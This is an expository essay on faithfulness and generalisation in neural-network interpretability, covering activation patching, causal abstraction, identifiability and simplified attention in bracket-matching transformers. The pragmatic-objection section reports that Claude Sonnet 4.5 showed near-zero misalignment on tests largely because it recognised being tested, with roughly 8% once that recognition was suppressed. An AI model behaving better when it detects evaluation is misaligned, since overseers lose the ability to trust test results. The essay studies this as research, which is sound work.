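# Faithfulness and generalisation in interpretability: why an explanation must track what causes a model's behaviour

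## What an explanation of a neural network is, and what faithful means

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on example data. No programmer writes the steps that the trained network performs. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every parameter, rerun any input exactly and look up each intermediate result. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), knowing all these details is not the same as understanding the whole. There are too many multiplications for a person to follow. Researchers therefore look for an explanation, which is something shorter that they can put in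 place of the calculation.

People usually want an explanation of a neural network to help them predict what it will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, equates understanding a network with being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as spotting dangerous behaviour before it does harm. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a demanding standard, because people build explanations from particular inputs.

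### From text to prediction

Most of the research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for non-experts, reports that one large model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A transformer then turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards and that researchers in this field often study, each list holds 768 numbers.

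The lists pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the list that is already there:

new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

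A transformer keeps a running total at every position, which researchers call the residual stream. Every component reads from this total and adds to it, so a change at one point can affect everything after it. In GPT-2, the MLP block reads the total after the attention heads have added to it. Much of the later literature takes its notation for this from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

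For a given position, an attention head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, with the weights summing to one. It then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier word in effect copies some information about that word forward.

After the last layer, a final multiplication converts the running total into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities, so a token whose logit is higher than another's by d is e^d times as probable. The network's activations at any internal point are the numbers it computes there for a given input.

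### The indirect object identification task

An English speaker would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) turns such sentences into a test named indirect object identification, or IOI. Each sentence introduces two people and repeats one of them as the giver, and the correct next word is the other name. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the giver's 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the names was 3.56, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words that aren't names.

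Wang and colleagues also offered a three-step rule as an explanation: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They attributed the steps to 26 attention heads. Researchers call such a group a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task.

### What an interpretability method returns

An explanation can be a rule in words, but some methods produce other kinds. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening clause. The result is an accuracy figure, and high accuracy shows that the activations contain that information. Dimensionality reduction keeps the few directions along which activations vary most, so that a person can plot them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations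 as a combination of a few active "features" from a dictionary of thousands, and each feature then gets a label. A transcoder replaces a layer's calculation with a sparse substitute.

Sharkey and colleagues sort this work by its starting point. Reverse engineering starts with parts of the network and looks for their roles, while concept-based work starts with a concept a person has in mind and looks for parts that correspond to it. Both produce an explanation that is smaller than the network and leaves something out. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such after-the-fact methods are weak because training rewards a network for good predictions and does not push it to form parts that match a person's descriptions. They argue for building the descriptions into training instead. They are partly promoting their own product, but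 they also describe a widely accepted problem with probes, which is that a network can hold information it never uses.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard account of what a good explanation must do comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates two qualities that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A system that learns from human-written explanations to produce fluent reasons for a model's decisions may give very plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They consider this possibly the worst case, because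 the judge will act on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their examples, a system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for a model's answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what the model relied on.

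They draw two rules for testing from this. The first is that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model. The second is that tests should not score explanations against correct answers, because a model's errors need explaining as much as its successes do. When an explanation makes its own predictions, researchers can measure its fidelity, which is how often those predictions match the model's decisions. When an explanation cannot be run like a program, researchers can give people the explanation and the input and ask them to guess the model's output.

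But fidelity measures whether outputs agree, and two procedures can produce the same outputs in different ways. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the standard example of sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate steps to match, layer by layer, over a specified range of inputs. Only explanatory faithfulness captures what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by the model's process. Papers on circuits often compute a single number and call it faithfulness, but "faithfulness score" is a better term because the number usually compares only outputs.

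No explanation can be perfectly faithful on any of these accounts. An explanation approximates the model, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of possible inputs.

### Agreement on new inputs

An explanation generalises if it still agrees with the network on inputs that were not used to build it. Inputs are in distribution if they come from the same source as those used to build the explanation, and out of distribution if they differ from them systematically. The explanation has to match what the network does, including its mistakes. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) applies this standard by measuring how often a network and a simplified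 copy of it make the same prediction. When one simplified copy matched deeply nested brackets slightly better than the original did, the paper still counted the difference as a mismatch.

The three-step rule for IOI shows why this matters. It gives "Mary" whether John hands over an apple or a set of keys, but GPT-2 small often fails when the object is "the keys". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested the model on 300 IOI sentences with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%), against 7.5% of the others. Over five random draws of sentences, the failure rate for keys never fell below 75%. The paper counts a success only if the first word the model generates is the right name, which is stricter than the scoring used by Wang and colleagues. An answer that isn't a name therefore counts as a failure even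 if "Mary" still scores higher than "John". The rule may still describe how the model chooses between two names, but it fails as an explanation of the model's next word because it gives the correct answer where the model does not.

In another change to the sentence, Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the giving, so that both names occur twice. Read literally, the rule discards both names and so predicts neither. GPT-2 small still favoured the correct name most of the time, but it scored the giver higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver, added as a control, had no such effect. The explanation was useful here, because its claim that the model detects repeated names led Wang and colleagues to this test, although they concede that someone could have found such sentences without it. The sentences are ordinary, but whether or not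 GPT-2 small saw similar ones in training, they are out of distribution for the explanation, because the templates behind it contained nothing like them.

### Intervening on the network

Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone which internal steps produced them, or from activations alone whether later steps use the information they contain. To find out, they intervene by changing an activation, letting the rest of the calculation run and seeing what happens to the output. The most common form of intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs, which go as follows for the IOI sentence.

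1. In the clean run, the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with the value stored from the clean run.

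If the patched model swings back towards "Mary", that head carries information which matters to the choice. To measure the swing, let LD stand for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the clean run gave 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 1.4, for example, the effect would be 4.9/7, or 0.7. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Repeating the patched run for each of the model's 144 heads shows where the relevant information travels.

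Activations can also be copied the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that this is a different experiment. Restoring a clean activation ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one ("noising") tests whether the clean activation was necessary. If a later component needs signals from two heads at once, restoring either signal alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either alone breaks it. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one leaves it intact.

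The choice of corrupted sentence matters just as much, because patching detects only what differs between the two sentences. Both sentences above contain a repeated name, so a head that only registers that some name has occurred twice will look irrelevant. If the corrupted sentence instead has "Alice" in place of the second "John", the same head may turn out to be essential.

Ablation is similar to patching but blunter. It removes a component's contribution to see what breaks, and researchers usually replace that contribution in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of what they receive, and zero can be far from it. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang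 and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had used ordinary IOI sentences, the ablation would have kept the information that a name repeats, because a name repeats in all of them. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, such as a sentence in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys the flowers. This is the same as activation patching, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) use the two terms interchangeably in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The choice of ablation method can change which circuit a researcher recovers from the same model and task, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

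An intervention can show that a plausible explanation is wrong, as it did for a model's failures on sentences about keys. Using a sparse autoencoder, Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the feature most strongly associated with failure. It was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones, and its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys. This suggested that the model mistook household keys for cryptographic ones and lost track of the names. If that were the cause, removing the feature's contribution should have raised accuracy sharply. But when they subtracted it on all 45 sentences about keys, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The cause may still lie in several features together, or in an earlier layer.

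Some recent definitions include such tests. For Madsen and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a set tolerance, and if those interventions keep the network in states that its training covered. Zero ablation can easily violate the second condition. Even a well-chosen intervention is made on particular prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results don't show how a model behaves on other prompts. Output comparisons have the same limit. This leaves open when an explanation's agreement with a network on known inputs justifies trusting it on new ones.

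## The argument: why matching outputs on known inputs is not enough

A researcher who has checked an explanation on some inputs usually wants to rely on it for others. According to the standard argument, this is justified only if the explanation follows the network's internal steps.

1. Many different computations give the same outputs on any limited set of inputs.
2. The network will process new inputs by its own mechanism, whatever a researcher believes about it.
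3. An explanation that follows this mechanism will change its answer when the network does. An explanation that reaches the same outputs by another route has no such tie to the network.
4. So only an explanation that follows the mechanism gives a reason to expect agreement on new inputs.

Step 1 follows from counting. Steps 2 and 3 need qualification, and the word "only" in step 4 is too strong.

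### Two bits that always agree

Suppose a model takes two bits, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. A researcher has only seen inputs where x1 = x2, which are (0,0) and (1,1). A rule that turns two bits into one must give an answer for each of the four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. The known inputs fix two of the four answers, so four of the rules match the model on every input the researcher has seen.

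| Explanation | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | Agreement if 20% of later inputs have unequal bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It reads x1" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| "It reads x2" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| "Both bits must be 1" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| "At least one bit must be 1" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

All four score 100% on the known inputs. "It reads x2" is wrong on every input with unequal bits, so it falls to 80%. The two 90% figures assume that (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common.

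The number of rival rules grows quickly with the size of the input. With n bits there are 2^n possible inputs, and if a researcher has seen k of them, 2^(2^n − k) rules fit everything seen. With ten bits, a researcher who has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs is still left with 2^24 rules, or about 16.8 million. Most of them are bizarre, and a researcher would sensibly prefer a simple one, but that preference doesn't settle whether the model reads x1 or x2, because the two rules are equally simple.

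Fresh inputs from the same source don't help if the bits always agree there too. Even if the bits differ on one input in a thousand on average, a fresh sample of 1,000 will contain no such input about 37% of the time, and the explanation "it reads x2" will again match every output.

### Changing one internal value

Suppose the model copies x1 into an internal cell h1 and x2 into a cell h2, then outputs the value in h1. On input (1,1), overwriting only h1 with 0 changes the output to 0, while overwriting only h2 with 0 leaves the output at 1. If the model had used x2 instead, only the change to h2 would have affected the output. If it had required both bits to be 1, either change would have produced 0, and if it had required at least one, neither change would have mattered. Two interventions on a single known input therefore distinguish all four explanations.

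Edits can do this because they create a combination of h1 and h2 values that no known input creates. Setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 1 puts the model in the state that the input (0,1) would produce, so the researcher has in effect tested an unseen input. In a large network, an edit can also produce a state that no text would produce, and the result may then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on new inputs.

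The interventions show that the output depends on h1, but not where h1 gets its value. On the known inputs, h1 always equals both x1 and x2, so a researcher who couldn't trace the connections might take it for the copy of x2. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, uses this gap to object to causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers as a theoretical foundation for the field. Roughly, a simple algorithm is a valid abstraction of a network if a researcher can match their variables so that every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same result.

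The algorithm in the puzzle is a chain of three variables, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, each of which copies the one before. The post correctly matches Y2 to h1 and Y3 to the output, but it matches Y1 to x2. If we set Y2 to 1 on the input (0,0), the chain holds 0, 1, 1. Setting h1 to 1 in the network leaves x2 at 0 and turns the output to 1, which gives the same three values. This check succeeds for both values of Y2 and both known inputs, so the chain is a valid abstraction by the post's definition, although it makes x2 the cause of the output. The match fails on the input (1,0), where the chain gives 0, 0, 0 and the network gives 0, 1, 1.

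One could object that the chain is a fine abstraction as long as the bits stay equal. The post replies that people study mechanisms to predict outputs on inputs they haven't tried, and it treats the puzzle as a sign of a fundamental limitation. A narrower reading fits the example better, which is that the problem lies in the post's definition. It allows interventions only on variables between input and output, so no check tests the link from the input to h1. On (0,0), setting Y1 to 1 would make the chain output 1, while setting x2 to 1 would leave the network's output at 0, which would expose the mistake. But setting x2 to 1 amounts to running the network on (0,1), which the puzzle excludes, so the remaining option is to inspect how the network computes h1.

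A commenter suggested keeping the chain but adding the condition "x1 = x2", because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and break on contrived ones. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the chain a good account of the mechanism. The condition is still useful to someone who only wants predictions, because it shows where they stop being reliable.

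### Where faithfulness and generalisation come apart

Faithfulness and generalisation often go together. A researcher who discovers that a network only adds its two inputs can predict its output for numbers nobody has tried. The explanation "it reads x2" is wrong about the mechanism, and its predictions fail when the bits differ. Friedman and colleagues found real failures of this kind in simplified copies of attention models.

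But an unfaithful explanation can also keep working. Someone who mistakes one sorting algorithm for another will still predict every sorted list correctly, and will go wrong only on questions about the steps, such as what would happen if an intermediate result were damaged. A regularity in the world can have the same effect. Suppose a model reads x1, and x1 and x2 come from two wires attached to one switch. The explanation "it reads x2" will predict the model's output until a wire breaks, while "it reads x1" will still be right afterwards. We have good reason to expect both explanations to agree with the model before the break, but for "it reads x2" that reason is a fact about the inputs rather than the model. This is why "only" is too strong in step 4.

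A faithful explanation can also fail on new inputs, which is a harder case for the argument. Suppose the model has a third bit, t, and outputs x1 when t is 0 and the opposite of x1 when t is 1. Every known input has t = 0. "It reads x1" is then a correct account of every known run, including the internal steps. Activation patching between known runs will confirm it, because the cell that holds t contains 0 in all of them and copying it changes nothing. If 5% of later inputs have t = 1, the explanation will be wrong on all of those, and agreement will fall to 95%. GPT-2 small's trouble with sentences about keys may be a natural example, if the three-step rule correctly describes how the model chooses between names.

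Step 2 is therefore true but easy to misread. The network does process new inputs by its own mechanism, but that mechanism is the whole network, and the tested inputs may have exercised only part of it. Another comment on *A small foundational puzzle* generalises this point. In its example, the known inputs are numbered from 1 to n, and the network receives each number along with its input. A second network ignores any number up to n but adds 1 to its outputs for any higher number. An explanation that holds for the original network on the known inputs also holds for the second network on those inputs, but it fails on the first input with a higher number. A proof that covers every input can rule out such a network, but a finite set of tests cannot do so without some further assumption about what networks are like.

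Redundancy can hide causes even on inputs that a researcher tests. Counterfactual tests check whether removing a component changes the output, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that they miss causes when several are each sufficient. For example, if a model needs only one of two bits to be 1, and h1 and h2 each carry one bit, switching off either component alone on (1,1) changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. An explanation that left out either component would fail on inputs where only that component's bit is 1.

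Mueller also warns that dependencies of this kind aren't always transitive. Suppose a change in A moves B from 1 to 2, while C depends only on whether B is above zero. A affects B, and setting B to 0 would affect C, but A has no effect on C. A researcher who builds a causal diagram one link at a time can therefore draw a path between two variables even when the first has no effect on the second.

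### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, attribute many of the failures of explanations on new inputs to claims stronger than the evidence behind them. They grade both claims and evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs. Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let h stand for the activations at one layer and y for whether the model refuses.

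1. Association: do the activations predict refusal? In symbols, does p(y | h) differ from p(y)? An accurate probe shows that a classifier can read refusal from this layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal.
2. Intervention: does setting the activations to some value h′ change how often the model refuses? Here the comparison is between p(y | do(h := h′)) and p(y), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse.
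3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt the model complied with a harmful request, so what change to its activations would have made it refuse? The answer holds for that run and doesn't by itself extend to other prompts.

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Research on BERT, an older language model, illustrates this for association and intervention. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, and later work in which removing that information had very little effect on the model's performance. BERT seems hardly to have used the information, although its activations contained it.

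The line between intervention and counterfactual is less clear for a neural network. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the intervention rung, because a true counterfactual has to hold fixed everything else that shaped the run. But a network that computes without randomness has only its input to hold fixed, and *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) treats the input this way. On that reading, a researcher can settle a counterfactual about one activation by rerunning the same prompt with the activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To determine whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, someone must first decide which activations count as recognising it.

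The published versions of the argument also disagree about what the top rung of the ladder covers. The abstract of *Position* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, equates counterfactuals with predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. The longer text treats a counterfactual as a claim about one run that doesn't carry over to other inputs. If the longer text is right, reaching the top rung is not enough by itself to make an explanation generalise. For generalisation, Joshi and colleagues use transportability, another idea from causal inference, which concerns when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. They add that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools for assessing transportability.

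### What the evidence can single out

Evidence from the right rung may still fit several explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, and explanations that fit equally well form an equivalence class. For the two-bit model, four explanations fit the outputs on the known inputs. Overwriting h1 and h2 leaves only one, provided the researcher knows which cell copies which bit. Joshi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sentiment and topic. If all the cheerful texts in a dataset were about holidays and all the gloomy ones about illness, analysing those texts could not separate a direction for mood from a direction for subject. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

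Methods that learn features without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, have an algebraic version of the problem. Suppose an encoder r turns activations x into features and a decoder q turns the features back into activations. For any reversible remixing a of the features, the encoder a⁻¹∘r and decoder q∘a give exactly the same reconstruction, because q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)). But a feature that responds only to speech in one solution may respond to a blend of speech and music in another.

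A sparse autoencoder must also use few features at a time, which rules out many of these remixings, but Joshi and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee a unique solution. They recommend data in which concepts vary separately enough for a mathematical proof of uniqueness to apply. Someone must still check that the proof's assumptions hold where people will use the features, and even a uniquely recovered feature may be one the network doesn't use.

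Interventions can also leave several explanations tied. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post in a series on choosing between circuits, compares the possible subcircuits of a toy network on four inputs. Several scored perfectly on denoising (sufficiency), and several on noising (necessity). One set of neurons came out ahead only when the post measured the effect of everything outside each subcircuit. Even then, different ways of connecting those neurons scored the same.

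### How often claims outrun their evidence

To measure how common overstatement is, Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggests. Probing counts as association and patching as intervention, while wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit" counts as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) used wording above the method's rung, including 23 that were two rungs above it. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers, which more often describe what a method achieved than what happens inside a model.

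These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of grading, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, repeated it with the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.66 for the method's rung, 0.56 for the wording's rung, and only 0.11 for the graders' confidence in their own answers. The models also learned from overlapping text, so they may share mistakes. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

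The coding rules were also strict. They treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they treated "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although it may only mean the one the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or a "the", the rate fell to 47.0%. They say that the count concerns wording and is no evidence that the findings are unreliable. It also cannot show that overstated claims hold up worse on new inputs than careful ones, which their position requires.

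### The pragmatic objection

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that useful work doesn't have to wait for faithful explanations. Their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now measures its progress on proxy tasks. Researchers can score a proxy task today, and success on it should persuade them that they are closer to their real goal. For example, researchers might try to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test, in the hope of learning how to do the same with future models.

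Nanda and colleagues take their leading example from Anthropic. On the company's existing tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0%, but largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. The researchers understood very little of how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders, in which the field had invested heavily, did not beat this simple method. Yet Nanda and colleagues also say that a core difficulty in such work is verifying that the new behaviour isn't just a side effect of the intervention. The 8% figure isn't enough to rule that out, because it doesn't show what mechanism produced the behaviour.

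They also report that, contrary to their prediction, classifiers built on a few readable features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data. The argument from mechanism doesn't strictly imply that they should, since a readable feature need not be a faithful one. But the result does count against assuming that a method will be robust because people can read it. Nanda and colleagues also complain that when researchers disable one component of a network, others may take over its work, so interventions don't give clear results. This is a practical form of the redundancy Mueller describes.

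A good benchmark score can still mislead. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector which only catches explicit admissions would do very well on a test but miss strategic deception. They urge researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution of inputs. They also accept predictions drawn from an explanation as proxy tasks, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes a milder position, proposing to judge research both by how well it explains models and by what its explanations let people do.

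Joshi and colleagues reply that this position depends on the identifiability requirement it tries to avoid, because success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on unfamiliar data. They argue that the classifiers failed because the training data did not determine which features should carry over, and that identifiability theory makes such a failure predictable.

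The reply is logically sound, because a proxy task on which x1 always equals x2 can't justify any prediction about unequal bits. But a researcher could fix that task by adding inputs with unequal bits, without looking inside the model. Joshi and colleagues themselves count stress tests as evidence that can narrow the possibilities. It becomes hard to avoid looking inside when nobody knows which inputs are relevant or can produce them, as with the hidden bit t.

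The reply also does not show that researchers who start from identifiability produce explanations that generalise better. Its account of the failed classifiers came after they had failed, and Joshi and colleagues concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

Another open problem is the choice of variables. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that someone must define the variables before causal inference can begin, and that this step is subjective. Karimi, by contrast, argues that a true causal model exists and is necessary and sufficient for explaining AI systems. But the paper defines an accurate and complete explanation as one that matches the true causal model's predictions, so the theorem nearly restates the definition. Karimi also grants that a network's exact causal model, its full calculation, is too large for people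 to follow, and that they need a coarser one. Choosing that coarser model involves the same subjective step of defining variables.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the pragmatic direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and that it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This decision about priorities is not evidence about whether success at a proxy task carries over to new inputs. Some of the reasons for it even favour causal explanations. The team wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An explanation that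 merely matches the model's output cannot show this, because it does not identify what caused the behaviour in that particular run.

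## Summaries of activations that fit one dataset and fail on the next

Researchers often explain part of a network by summarising its activations on a set of inputs. They may keep only the directions along which the activations vary most, or describe a neuron by the sentences that activate it most strongly. Both summaries depend on the chosen inputs as well as on the network.

### Simplifying attention in a bracket-matching model

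Friedman and colleagues tested summaries of attention in small transformers trained on nested brackets. The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. At every closing bracket, the model must find the most recent opening bracket that has no partner yet. In "( [ ] { } )", for example, the last bracket has to be round because only the first bracket is still open. The researchers scored only the harder cases, where the opening and closing brackets were at least ten positions apart.

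Each model had two layers, each with one attention head. Plots of the activations suggested that the first head computed the nesting depth at each position (opening brackets so far minus closing ones), and that the second used this depth to find the matching bracket. Other researchers had written a similar algorithm by hand for the same task.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to. In these models, each query or key is a list of 32 numbers. The head multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in a key and adds the products to get a score for that key's position. It then exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, which gives the attention weights. Friedman and colleagues made three simplifications to this process, all in the second head.

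1. Singular vectors: they collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and used singular value decomposition, a standard form of dimensionality reduction, to rank directions by how much of the variation each accounts for. They kept the first few directions, discarded whatever part of each key and query lay outside them, and recomputed the weights.
2. Cluster centres: they sorted the same keys into a fixed number of groups, and did the same separately for the queries. They then replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest group before computing the weights.
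3. One-hot attention: they left the keys and queries alone, but gave the position with the highest score a weight of 1 and every other position 0. This needs no sample of data.

The rest of the model then ran as usual, so each simplified copy made its own predictions.

### Where the copies and the original disagreed

A copy of the model that kept only four of 32 dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. It often disagreed with the original on unseen patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. Copies built from cluster centres also matched the original less well on unseen patterns.

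The original model was right about 75% of the time on a test set with deeper nesting than it saw in training. An eight-dimensional copy did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded. Someone relying on the copy would have concluded that the original could barely handle deeper nesting.

One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It closely matched the original model on every other test, but was slightly more accurate on deeply nested sentences. At these depths the original often gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave some weight to others, which could make the answer wrong. One-hot attention was also unfaithful, because it removed this interference.

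According to the paper's appendix, the test set of familiar patterns, which the paper calls in-distribution, contains only sentences of up to 30 tokens, much shorter than those in the training set. The researchers also drew new sentences from the training distribution. Almost all of these had unseen patterns, because the number of possible patterns grows very fast with length, and the results were nearly identical to those on long sentences with unseen patterns. So the four-dimensional copy failed on typical inputs from the distribution used to build it. The comparison shows that a check on short, familiar sentences can be misleading, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a change in distribution than it first appears. The test with deeper nesting does not have this problem.

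### Copying names in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Each model had 16 attention heads, and they simplified one head at a time using singular vectors. They counted agreement between the simplified and original models only where the original was right.

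Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the models had not seen. It was no lower on more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and for names already used in the function, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords.

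One head stood out because keeping only 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the unseen languages. It seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The simplification was already poor on Java, so failure to generalise explains only part of the low agreement on the unseen languages. An average over all heads and characters would have hidden most of the damage.

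### Why a direction with little variance can matter

The strongest directions in the bracket models' keys and queries encoded, among other things, whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. The simplified copies kept this information but blurred the exact depth, which may explain why they tended to pick an earlier bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number.

A test can miss this. Suppose each key has two numbers. The first is 5 at even depths and −5 at odd depths. The second is −1 at depths 1 and 2, and 1 at depths 3 and 4. If all four depths are equally common, the variances are 25 and 1, so the first number accounts for 25/26, or about 96%, of the variance. Consider a closing bracket at depth 4 with the query (1, 1).

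| Depth of opening bracket | Key | Score | Weight | Score from first number only | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−5, −1) | −6 | 0% | −5 | 0% |
| 2 | (5, −1) | 4 | 12% | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | (−5, 1) | −4 | 0% | −5 | 0% |
| 4 | (5, 1) | 6 | 88% | 5 | 50% |

The full head attends mainly to the correct bracket, but without the second number it can't distinguish depth 4 from depth 2. In a sentence nested only two deep, the first number is enough. A closing bracket at depth 2, with the query (1, −1), gives over 99.9% of its attention to the correct bracket with or without the second number. A researcher who tested only such sentences would see no loss from dropping the second number.

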